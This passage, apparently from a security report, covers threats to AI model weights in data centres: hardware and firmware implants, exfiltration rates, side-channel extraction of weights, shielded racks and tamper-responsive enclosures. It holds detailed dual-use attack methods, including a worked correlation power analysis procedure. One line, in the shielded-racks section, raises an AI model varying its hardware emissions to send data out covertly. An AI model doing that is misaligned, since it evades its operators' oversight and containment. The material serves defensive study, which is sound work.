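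Spare parts are another route for implants. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, mentions counterfeit chips in global distribution channels. A data centre that needs a replacement quickly may buy from a dealer it doesn't know well.

Malicious changes to firmware can also persist when a server passes from one user to another. In 2019, Eclypsium, a US firm that sells firmware security products, rented a whole server from a cloud provider, made a harmless change to its management controller's firmware and returned it. The change survived the provider's clean-up, so a malicious one would have remained when the next customer rented the server. Eclypsium has also warned that flaws in the controllers of NVIDIA's DGX servers would let a remote attacker install a lasting backdoor.

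Other researchers have also found such flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. According to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, in August 2026 the security firm runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. The firm's scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet. A state may therefore be able to get into a server's controller without intercepting the server.

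A compromised controller still can't expose the weights on an H100 in confidential mode, where it can read little beyond the card's health. The controller could restart the server with that mode off, but a key server that checks attestation would then not release the key to the weights. A compromised controller is more dangerous when accelerators run without these protections.

### What states have done

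The best evidence of implants added in transit comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In December 2013, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published an NSA catalogue of implants from around 2008. One device, listed at $500 including installation, used the processors' debugging port on Dell servers to keep spyware in place.

In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from 2010 that explained how such devices reached their targets. NSA staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed them opening a Cisco box. One implant first connected back to the agency after several months. Because the newsletter is the agency's own record, it leaves little doubt that a state has done this routinely. However, it covers network equipment and ordinary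 servers, and dates from before AI accelerators became common in data centres.

A more recent case involves AI servers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments to catch people diverting restricted chips to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. The report relies on anonymous sources, but it is specific and plausible. It suggests that a government can place devices inside AI servers, but a tracker only needs to report its location, so the case doesn't show that anyone has stolen weights from such a server.

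The pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024 are stronger evidence of what a state can do with a supply chain. Israel had sold Hezbollah thousands of devices with explosives built into the batteries. Reuters later reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious. Few server implants will involve that much effort, but those from an operation in RAND's class OC5 could.

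The most famous story about server implants has much weaker support. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had put tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An investigations firm that Supermicro hired tested current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

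Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. If the operation was as large as Bloomberg described, one should probably have surfaced by now. Such an implant is feasible, though that isn't evidence that the operation happened. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that a very small component on a Supermicro board could alter the management controller's firmware as it loaded.

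Altered circuits on a die are the least documented kind of implant. In 2012, two researchers reported a hidden way into an FPGA sold for military use, but its manufacturer denied designing in a backdoor, and a leftover test feature could explain it. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 accelerator. NVIDIA denied the allegation, and the regulator published no proof. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) consider the threat serious but acknowledge in *HAMLOCK* that nobody has observed widespread incidents in AI accelerators. That is only mildly reassuring, because such a Trojan would be so hard to find.

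### What researchers have demonstrated

In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins added a $2 chip, about 5 millimetres across, to the board of a Cisco firewall. The project cost less than $200, including tools. When the firewall started, the chip impersonated an administrator and created an account for an outside attacker. Elkins needed to open the firewall on a bench before its owner installed it, the same access the NSA had. The firewall accepted commands that arrived from inside its own case, so the chip didn't have to break any encryption.

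*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* describes a hardware Trojan that copies model weights from small devices with both an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi radio. The Trojan reads the weights from memory and hides one byte in each Wi-Fi frame by slightly weakening parts of the frame's opening signal. An ordinary receiver uses that signal only to synchronise and then discards it. The attacker's receiver, within Wi-Fi range, measures the differences in signal strength and rebuilds the model.

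The researchers calculated from the timing of Wi-Fi frames that a busy connection could leak 3,105 bytes per second. Stealing their largest model, a 22-megabyte image classifier, would take 1 hour and 58 minutes at that rate. The model began to lose accuracy when fewer than one bit in ten million arrived wrong, so transmission errors may make large models harder to steal. With a weak signal, the attacker would have to collect nine copies and take a majority vote on every bit, increasing the total time to about 18 hours.

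This attack assumes that the design house or the foundry is malicious or has been bribed, and that the attacker already knows the model's architecture. The Trojan increased the use of the chip's logic by about one per cent. The prototype's FPGA was too small to hold an accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They tested the leak but left the harder step, connecting the Trojan to a real accelerator's memory without detection, for later work. The attack also relies on hijacking a Wi-Fi radio, which data-centre accelerators don't have.

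HAMLOCK sabotages a model instead of stealing it. The attacker slightly changes the weights so that up to three neurons respond very strongly to a chosen pattern, such as a red square in an image. On an unaltered chip, the model still classifies images containing the pattern correctly, so tests of the model don't reveal the attack. A chip altered for the attack detects when those neurons respond strongly and changes the model's answer. The attack worked every time on three standard sets of images.

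The Trojan needs only a few simple comparisons on the chip, which add as little as 0.01 per cent to its area and power. But the attacker must control the chip's design or manufacture and have full access to the weights, and so would have no reason to steal them. Amgain and colleagues limit their claim to specialised chips in small devices and exclude commercial GPUs. They call the Trojan practically undetectable, but they base this on its size and didn't run hardware detection tests.

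The demonstration closest to a real AI data centre appeared on 29 October 2026, in a study that Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes as a partnership with NVIDIA. The researchers altered a model's weights after the machine had loaded them into memory. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Each attack took less than a minute, and the model's users would not have noticed it.

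Kalaycı (2026) explains in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that the attacker needed control of either the management controller or a data processing unit, which is a network card with its own processor. Certain protections also had to be off. NVIDIA responded that strong memory-access protections block this route. This is consistent with the attack working on a carelessly configured machine, and an implant added before installation might switch the protections off. Two outside hardware experts found the results credible. Eclypsium sells products against this kind of attack, so it benefits if the threat looks large.

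The study is about changing answers, but it also matters for theft because Kalaycı reports that an attacker who controls the data processing unit can read the machine's memory as well as change it. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, adds that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker who can reach the host through software has little need for a hidden chip.

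### Getting the data out

An implant that can read the weights still has to deliver them to someone. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁶ bits per second = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

The implant would have to transmit without a break for three months, and nobody could notice the traffic or replace the machine in that time. Smaller prizes are far easier:

| Channel | 256-bit key | 10-gigabyte model | 1-terabyte model |
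|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Wi-Fi signal, 3,105 bytes per second | 0.01 seconds | 37 days | 10 years |
| 1 megabit per second | Under a thousandth of a second | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | Under a millionth of a second | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |

The last row is an ordinary network connection. If an implant can use one unnoticed, the amount of data is not an obstacle, which is why some owners limit how much data can leave the building. The upper rows are more realistic for an implant with its own radio, because it has to send from inside a metal rack with little power and a small antenna.

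A small implant is therefore better used to steal a decryption key. The attacker must then get the encrypted weights some other way, but the implant can stay silent for months and transmit only for an instant. It could also copy a smaller model, which may still be worth having. A ten-billion-parameter model with one byte per weight fits in the middle column.

Some implants have nothing to send. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, described how to weaken a random number generator modelled on Intel's by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors. The output still passed standard tests for randomness, but the attacker could cut the real uncertainty from 128 bits to, for example, 32. If an accelerator made its session keys this way, someone who recorded the encrypted traffic could try all the possibilities:

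2³² ≈ 4.3 billion

An ordinary computer can do this quickly. The attacker would still have to record the traffic, but the altered chip would never behave suspiciously.

Attackers could use repairs to remove stolen data as well as to add implants. An implant could store data on a memory chip until its board fails, or appears to fail, and then leave the building with the broken part. An owner can prevent this by destroying failed boards on site, but then cannot return them under warranty.

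### Finding an altered die

Inspectors can test a suspect chip in three main ways. They can feed it inputs and look for wrong outputs, compare its power use or timing with that of a good chip, or take it apart and examine it. Testing inputs seldom works, because a Trojan can stay inactive until it receives an input that no inspector will try. It also misses a Trojan that leaks data constantly, like the Wi-Fi one, because the chip's outputs are still correct.

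The second method requires a chip known to be free of malicious changes, which *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls a golden chip. If the foundry is the suspect, it made every available chip, so none can be assumed clean. Normal manufacturing variation can also hide a Trojan that adds 0.01 per cent to a chip's power use. The same paper warns that a foundry could disable Trojan-detection circuits that the designer built into the chip.

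The best figures on detection come from taking chips apart. In a 2023 study, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared electron microscope images of four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes, with their design files. One team had made 40 small changes to the files, and the other had to find them. For this test, changing the files has the same effect as altering the chips and is much cheaper. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the second team found 37 of the changes, or 92.5 per cent. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million logic cells, or about one in every 3,000.

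At that rate, checking a security processor with a million gates would produce about 330 false alarms, which a few analysts could work through. Checking an entire H100 would produce nearly seven million, assuming four transistors per gate. The rate would probably be higher for a 5 nm-class chip. Only NVIDIA and its manufacturing partners have the design files, so an AI company can't make this comparison without their help.

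Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Their improved software found all the changes that the first team had missed. But in the cell libraries for all four nodes, they also found pairs of cells that do different things and look identical or nearly identical from the back of the chip. Many pairs were opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The smallest node had the most pairs. The researchers used such pairs to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor. The backdoor gives ordinary software full control, and an inspector couldn't see it in these images.

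A more sensitive microscope technique might separate some of the pairs, but using it on a whole die would be expensive. It is cheaper to check a library for look-alikes first and tell the design software not to use them. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the chip's area or speed. This has to be done before manufacture, so it can't help with accelerators already in service.

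All of these inspections destroy the chip. X-ray tomography builds a three-dimensional image and leaves the chip intact, but the image is too coarse unless it is made with a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

### Finding an altered board or altered firmware

A board is easier to inspect than a chip because its components are thousands of times larger than a transistor. Inspectors photograph it and compare it with a trusted sample, then use X-rays to look under the packages and between the board's layers. A careful comparison of the images should reveal an extra component like the one Elkins added.

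A component that replaces a legitimate one, with the same size and markings, is harder to detect. X-rays may show that the die inside is different, but an innocent part from a second supplier will also have a different die, and manufacturers change suppliers during production. A clean scan shouldn't be taken as proof either, given what happened with the pagers. The trusted sample used for comparison also needs to come from a source that the attacker couldn't reach. There seems to be no public trial on server boards as thorough as the one on chips, so nobody outside government can reliably estimate how often such inspections succeed.

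Firmware measurement, which fingerprints firmware at start-up for attestation, costs almost nothing per machine and can cover all of them. It catches altered firmware as long as the attacker doesn't control the component that takes the measurement. A compromised controller that measures itself can send the expected fingerprint. Measurement also can't catch firmware that the manufacturer signed without knowing it was flawed, or a component that only eavesdrops.

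The Eclypsium study also warned of an "integrity gap" between the model the machine checked while loading and the one now answering questions, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). A fingerprint taken at start-up can be out of date a minute later if another device can write to memory. Repeating the measurement shortens the time a change can go unnoticed. Confidential computing is meant to address the cause by blocking other devices from that memory.

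### Why samples miss a single target

Destructive tests can cover only a few machines, and careful X-ray inspection is too slow for a whole fleet, so owners check a sample. If a fraction f of a large delivery contains an implant, and the inspectors recognise it whenever they see it, the chance that a sample of n machines includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a delivery of 10,000 machines and a sample of 100, this gives:

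| Machines with an implant | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

Finding a single implant with 95 per cent confidence would mean inspecting 9,500 machines. If the inspection destroys them, that leaves 500.

A Trojan added at a foundry tends to be widespread because the foundry prints every chip with the same set of masks, so testing a sample of chips is a reasonable defence. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could make a second mask and alter only some of the chips, in which case a few clean samples wouldn't show that the whole batch is clean. A set of masks for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, which an OC5 operation could afford. But the foundry would then have to get the altered chips to the right customer, whereas an agency that intercepts a parcel can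 identify the customer from the address.

The owner can remove that advantage by choosing at random, after delivery, which machines will do the most sensitive work. Suppose the owner picks 100 of the 10,000 machines for that work and another 100 for inspection. The attacker would need implants in about 70 machines to have an even chance of reaching the sensitive group, and the inspectors would then have an even chance of finding one. Spare parts have to come from the same mixed stock, because the attacker can tell where a part will go if it is ordered for a particular machine.

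## Power and electromagnetic leakage

A working chip gives off signals that depend on the data inside it, so an attacker may be able to learn that data without altering the hardware or tapping a link. The attacker can measure the current the chip draws, or pick up its electromagnetic field with a probe or an antenna. Researchers call these unintended signals side channels. They used them to extract keys from smartcards in the 1990s, and more recently to recover parts of neural networks.

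### Why a chip gives away its data

A digital circuit holds each bit as a voltage on a wire. To change a 0 to a 1, a transistor lets charge flow in from the power supply, and to change it back, another transistor drains the charge away. A bit that stays the same draws almost no current. Changing a register from 0000 to 1111 flips four bits, so it uses roughly four times the energy of changing it from 0000 to 0001. The changing current also creates a changing magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can detect.

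Lee and colleagues stress that this leakage comes from how circuits work, not from a design mistake, so designers can't simply remove it.

### Testing guesses against measurements

The signal from one multiplication is usually too faint to read directly, because the rest of the chip is busy too. Correlation analysis gets around this by testing guesses against many measurements. The attacker has to know what data went in. To find one weight of a neural network, he works like this:

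1. He records the chip's power or field while it processes many different known inputs.
2. He guesses a value for the weight, multiplies it by each input, and counts the 1s in each product. These counts are his predicted leakage.
3. He does the same for every other value the weight could have.
4. He keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measurements.

Suppose the weight is 5, 9 or 11, and the attacker has four measurements in arbitrary units:

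| Known input | 1s predicted for weight 5 | 1s predicted for weight 9 | 1s predicted for weight 11 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Correlation with the measurements | 0.95 | −0.37 | −0.26 | |

A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, so the weight is probably 5. With only four measurements, a wrong guess could easily match by luck, so real attacks use thousands or millions.

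The method is powerful because it breaks a large secret into small pieces. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, but a cipher such as AES handles it as 32 bytes, so an attacker can guess one byte at a time, which takes 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses.

### Noise, parallel work and small numbers

The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly as

1 / correlation²

so halving the correlation quadruples the work. Anything that adds noise lowers the correlation, and on an accelerator most of the noise comes from other multiplications.

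*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) models an array of units that multiply the same input by different weights. An attacker who measures the whole array but predicts the power draw of only one unit must treat the others as noise. Even with no other noise, the useful signal almost vanishes beyond 16 units. An H100 does about half a million 8-bit multiplications in every clock cycle, so measuring its total power won't reveal individual weights. The attacker needs a probe small enough to pick out one part of the die.

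Parallel computation helps the attacker when many units use the same weight on different inputs. The attacker can then add up the predicted leakage from all the units, so activity that would otherwise be noise becomes part of the signal.

Low-precision numbers also cut both ways. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values and a 16-bit weight has 65,536, so there are fewer guesses to test. But some chips multiply four 8-bit weights at once and store only the sum, which forces the attacker to guess all four together:

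256⁴ ≈ 4.3 billion

He can avoid this by making three of the four inputs zero, provided he controls what enters that layer of the network.

### Recovering the architecture

A model's architecture leaks most easily, because each type and size of layer produces its own signal pattern. In December 2024, researchers published TPUXtract, an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for consumer and industrial devices. According to NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, they put a probe on top of the chip and recorded its electromagnetic field while it ran a model. They compared the first layer's pattern with 5,000 patterns recorded on an identical chip, took the best match, and used it to choose 5,000 candidates for the second layer. For a 50-layer model, this takes 250,000 comparisons, while trying every combination of layers would take 5,000⁵⁰, or about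 10¹⁸⁵.

TPUXtract identified the types, sizes and other settings of the model's layers with 99.91 per cent accuracy, but it doesn't recover the weights. The researchers describe the result as a way to recreate the model or a close substitute, though an attacker would still have to train the substitute.

Other teams have recovered architectures from further away. *Peering Inside the Black Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, presents ModelSpy, which picks up radio emissions from GPUs through walls. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) gives a range of up to six metres with an antenna that fits in a bag, and Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* gives an accuracy of up to 97.6 per cent. The attack would be much harder in a hall with thousands of GPUs running at similar frequencies.

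An attacker may be able to use a GPU's own sensors instead of an antenna. *Energon* (2025) infers the architecture of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from a GPU's power use and temperature. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) is among the few studies to measure a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA's A100. Software running under an ordinary user account read the chip's built-in power sensor every 20 milliseconds while another user's model was running. In a separate test, a program with access to only a small slice of the GPU could read the power of the whole device. The study concerns the data a model is processing, not its weights. An A100 runs about 28 million clock cycles in 20 milliseconds, so each reading combines far too much work to reveal a single weight.

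### Recovering weights

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*, 2023) were the first to extract weights from GPUs through a physical side channel. They attacked two small NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, while the boards ran an image classifier whose architecture they already knew. They removed the heatsinks, held a probe close to the hardware, and used an identical board to learn when each weight leaked.

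On the Jetson Nano, the researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers after ten days of recording. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer but couldn't recover any from later layers, which combine four weights at a time. They lacked the computing resources to extract the rest of the model, which has millions of parameters, but believe that a company or state with enough money could do it.

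A follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), needed far fewer measurements. It attacked tensor cores, the matrix units that also perform most of the computation in large GPUs. On the Orin Nano, groups of 32 threads multiply the same weights by different inputs, so the team predicted the leakage of a whole group at once. They recovered all 288 weights of a small network's first layer. For one weight, combining three such predictions reduced the number of recordings needed to just over 10,000.

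In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues then tested a large consumer card, the RTX 4090, running a language model with one billion parameters, using an antenna a metre away behind glass. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation and ranked 5,106 candidates for the last one. In three attempts, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. This is evidence that weights leak at a distance, but the researchers say that exploiting the leak isn't yet practical.

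| Attack | Device | Distance | Measurements | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Probe on the chip | Not stated | Layer settings, 99.91% accuracy |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | Probe close to the hardware | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe close to the hardware | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 316 weights |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe close to the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | 288 weights |
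| Kraken | RTX 4090 | One metre, through glass | 2 million | Single weights, narrowed to a few candidates |
| ModelSpy | GPUs | Up to six metres, through walls | Not stated | Layer structure, up to 97.6% accuracy |

A model's outputs can leak too. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe to a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and identified with 97.2 per cent accuracy which of 50 sensitive words a small language model was writing. Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets an AI company should protect, because a rival could use them to train an imitation of the model.

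### From a small board to a model on many chips

BarraCUDA needed about five minutes of computing on one GPU to work out each 8-bit weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would take

10¹² × 5 minutes ≈ 9.5 million years

of GPU time. An attacker can divide this among many machines, and Kraken suggests that the time per weight will fall, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave 95,000 years.

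Collecting the measurements may be harder still. Horvath and colleagues suggest that a data-centre GPU might need several probes to cover all of its processing blocks. An H100 has 132 of these blocks, so a model spread over ten H100s could need more than a thousand probes, all fitted under the coolers. The attacker also has to know the numbers entering each layer, which he can calculate only after recovering every earlier layer, and small mistakes add up. When the machine processes several users' requests together, he doesn't know the other users' inputs.

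Stealing all the weights of a leading model through power or electromagnetic leakage looks unrealistic, even for a state. A customised version of an open model is an easier target. Many companies customise a freely available model by training only a small set of extra weights, a method called LoRA, so a thief needs to steal only those weights and can download the rest.

A cryptographic key is the most plausible target, because it is short, a small circuit handles it, and researchers have decades of practice at extracting keys this way. Moradi and Schneider (2016), cited by Horvath and colleagues, used this kind of analysis on the encryption of three generations of Xilinx FPGAs, including the 7-Series. No one seems to have published such an attack on a data-centre accelerator's identity key. One obstacle is that the chip uses that key only rarely, for example when it starts. If each restart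 gave one measurement and took three seconds, as on AMD's server processors, a million measurements would take 35 days, which is feasible for a laboratory with a stolen chip.

### Masking, noise and filters

Masking, the splitting of a secret into random shares, can protect weights as well as keys. For a weight w, an input x and a fresh random number r, the chip could calculate

x × w = x × r + x × (w − r)

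Neither product alone reveals w. But the chip now does two multiplications instead of one, and some steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are harder to split this way. The extra work is acceptable in the small circuits that handle keys, but in the compute cores it would at least halve their speed. Shuffling the order of the multiplications adds less overhead and makes it harder for the attacker to know which weight he is measuring. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes retrofitting Edge TPUs with side-channel protection.

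Added noise makes an attack take longer. Ten times as much noise means about a hundred times as many measurements, so an attack that needed 300,000 would need 30 million. That could protect a session key that the chip soon replaces, but it helps less with weights or an identity key, which stay the same while the attacker keeps measuring.

Filters on the power supply smooth out the variations before they reach the building's wiring. Thiergart and colleagues ask for such filters to stop anyone from analysing the power lines outside the secure area. A probe on the circuit board still picks up the full signal because it sits on the chip's side of the filter. Filters also don't stop an attacker from reading the power sensor in the A100, but an operator can easily prevent that by letting only administrators read it.

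### Shielded racks

A metal enclosure weakens radio signals from the equipment inside. Horvath and colleagues think metal shielding would solve leakage at a distance without changing the chip. The draft SL5 standard specifies racks that provide 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz around systems that run the most sensitive models. Thiergart and colleagues consider the threat from foreign spies and also from an AI model that might vary its own hardware's emissions to send messages out.

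Decibels are logarithmic, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power:

10^(100/10) = 10¹⁰

A shielded rack of this kind lets out only one ten-billionth of the radio power. In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so an antenna one metre from the shielded rack would receive about as much power as one 100 kilometres from an unshielded rack. This is ample protection against someone in the next room with an antenna in a bag.

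Products on sale don't reach 100 dB over the whole range. ETS-Lindgren's *Test Enclosures 5260 SRE* (2026), a datasheet for a shielded rack, lists 100 dB at 10 gigahertz but only 60 dB for magnetic fields at 1 megahertz and 10 dB at 1 kilohertz, where a tenth of the power escapes. Low-frequency leakage is less of a threat to weights, because the leakage Kraken measured from the RTX 4090 was at 2.6 gigahertz, where the rack shields well, and slow signals mostly reveal how busy the machine is. The draft standard leaves open whether racks need the full 100 dB.

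Power is a bigger problem. The same rack comes with a 120-volt, 30-ampere supply, which provides 3.6 kilowatts. That is enough for five H100s but almost nothing else in the server, and AI racks commonly hold several times as many. A larger supply needs thicker cables and more cooling, and signals can leak through any cable, pipe or air vent that the builder doesn't filter or shield.

A shield, however strong, cannot stop a sensor inside the rack, such as an implant in a replacement part, from picking up the signal. The shield would block the implant's radio transmissions, but the implant could still send data out over the rack's network cable. Signals can also escape while a technician has the door open for a repair, and the shield does not protect an accelerator that a thief has removed from the rack.

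## Enclosures that detect intrusion

Unlike a shielded rack, a tamper-responsive enclosure detects intrusion and erases the keys inside, ideally before the intruder can reach them. Banks use such enclosures to protect hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers that hold the keys that protect customers' PINs. Such an enclosure around an accelerator would obstruct most of the attacks described so far, because an attacker would have to break through it to reach the hardware. It wouldn't help against an implant already inside when the enclosure was sealed.

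### From lid switches to meshes

In the earliest HSMs, opening the lid cut the power to the key memory. Anderson recounts in *Tamper Resistance* that attackers could cut through the casing instead, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors. But a maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products kept batteries and other parts that need servicing outside a core encased in solid epoxy potting. A patient attacker could still scrape the potting away with a knife and put a probe on a chip.

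High-end modules therefore surround the electronics with a mesh, a layer of fine conductors that an intruder has to cut. In the IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, the mesh was a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors. The potting around it had almost the same chemical make-up, so an attacker would struggle even to find the conductors. Inside the mesh, an aluminium shield and a filter on the power supply blocked the signals that side-channel attacks depend on. IBM put the shield inside the mesh to stop an attacker from cutting a slot in it, which would have acted as an antenna. The processor, the key memory and the alarm circuit were at the centre.

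The best modules also have sensors for temperature, radiation and voltage, because a mesh can't detect changes in them. Extreme cold makes memory hold its contents after the power fails, radiation can burn the contents into the memory, and an abnormal supply voltage can cause errors that help an attacker. A battery keeps the sensors and the key memory running when someone unplugs the module. If the mesh breaks or a sensor reading goes out of range, the alarm circuit erases the keys.

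Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the IBM 4758 between 2000 and 2005, but never found a way through its hardware. IBM's later modules, such as the 4765 and 4767, use the same principle.

### What a Level 4 certificate covers

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels, and government-licensed laboratories test modules against it. The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach Level 4. A Level 3 module must respond to tampering, but a simple mechanism can be enough. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an Amazon module with a hard metal case, a removable cover and a tamper switch. At Level 4, the detection must surround the module completely, and the module must also protect its secrets when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. The current version, FIPS 140-3, came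 into force in 2019 and largely refers to international standards. It also requires Level 4 modules to have protection against deliberately induced faults.

Anderson calls the gap between Levels 3 and 4 huge and writes that experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. IBM's engineers had proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three and made the sixth its Level 4.

Even so, a Level 4 certificate doesn't tell buyers how small a hole the module can detect or how much it would cost to defeat. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues compared IBM's module with HP's Atalla in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. The tracks on the most sensitive layer of IBM's mesh were at most 0.3 millimetres apart, while HP's were 1 millimetre apart. Yet HP obtained certificates for its module at both Level 3 and Level 4, and the only apparent difference was that the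 Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

Critics cited by Anderson complained that the standard also left out software flaws, the misuse of legitimate commands, and some kinds of side-channel analysis.

Few products reach the top level. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, made by IBM and a smaller company called Private Machines (*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). The number of valid certificates has probably changed since, because NIST planned to retire all remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 in September 2026.

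IBM designed the 4758 to stop "funded organizations", the highest of its three classes of attacker. By 2020, Anderson was including commercial competitors and even university teams in that class, and these are far less capable than RAND's OC5 attackers. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures on sale, but find it hard to estimate what each device would cost to break.

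### Measuring the resistance of a track

The simplest mesh is one long conductor that runs back and forth across a surface. A circuit passes a small current through it and measures the resistance. Cutting the conductor stops the current, and a short circuit between two parts of it lowers the resistance. The circuit monitors the conductor continuously, so it can raise the alarm almost at once.

How small a hole the mesh detects depends on its geometry. Suppose the tracks and the gaps between them are both 0.1 millimetres wide. A narrow drill can pass through a gap or only nick the edge of a track. To be certain of cutting right through a track wherever it lands, the drill has to span a track, a gap and another track:

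3 × 0.1 mm = 0.3 mm

A second layer of tracks that covers the gaps in the first reduces the smallest hole certain to cut a track to twice the track width. The payment-card industry's test rules limit tracks and gaps to about 0.15 millimetres, so with two such layers that hole is about 0.3 millimetres wide. If HP's mesh was a single layer, only a hole at least 3 millimetres wide was certain to cut a track.

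An attacker can defeat a resistance mesh by measuring the resistance between two points on a track, connecting a resistor of the same value across them, and cutting away the stretch in between. This is easiest when the mesh is a single loop with the same layout in every device, as in HP's module. IBM's supplier, GORE, varied the layout between devices, so an attacker couldn't practise on one and apply the result directly to another.

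An attacker also has to expose the track without breaking it. IBM's ABYSS system of the mid-1980s used fine wire wound loosely through epoxy, and Anderson explains that an attacker could slowly sandblast away the epoxy until the wires appeared, then bridge them. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose a live, battery-powered chip inside a banking token with similar protection.

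Measuring capacitance, the amount of charge that two conductors store between them at a given voltage, makes imitation harder because the values are tiny and a nearby tool or spare wire changes them. Immler and colleagues mention a battery-powered enclosure, said to meet Level 4, that detects intruding objects by their effect on capacitance.

### Deriving the key from the enclosure

If a security module's battery runs down, the keys are lost and the owner can no longer be sure that nobody has opened the module. Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery because it contains a physical unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose random manufacturing variations are the source of a secret key.

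The cover is a flexible circuit board 0.24 millimetres thick and 14 centimetres square. Sixteen electrodes on one layer cross 16 on another, and each of the 256 crossings acts as a small capacitor. Slight differences in the width and roughness of the copper give each crossing a slightly different capacitance. A measuring circuit sends opposite signals into two neighbouring electrodes and measures the resulting signal on an electrode that crosses both. The capacitance common to the two crossings cancels out, leaving a random difference of less than 0.3 per cent of the capacitance of a crossing. The cover provides 128 such differences.

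When the device starts, it does the following:

1. It checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the 128 differences and assigns each to one of 40 ranges.
3. It corrects small errors caused by noise and temperature, with the help of data that the manufacturer stored at the factory, and calculates the key.
4. It uses the key to decrypt its firmware and other secrets. If the key is wrong, they stay unreadable.

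While the power is off, the key isn't in memory, so the device doesn't have to guard or erase it. If someone drills through the cover during that time, the capacitances change and the device can't reproduce its key.

The researchers measured 115 covers and drilled into several of them. A 0.3-millimetre hole cut at least one electrode on each layer. An electrode on the first layer affects 16 differences, one on the second layer affects 8, and the two have one in common:

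16 + 8 − 1 = 23 differences

Each difference contributes at least 3.46 bits to the secret, so a single hole destroyed about 80 bits. An attacker would have to guess those bits even with all the other measurements.

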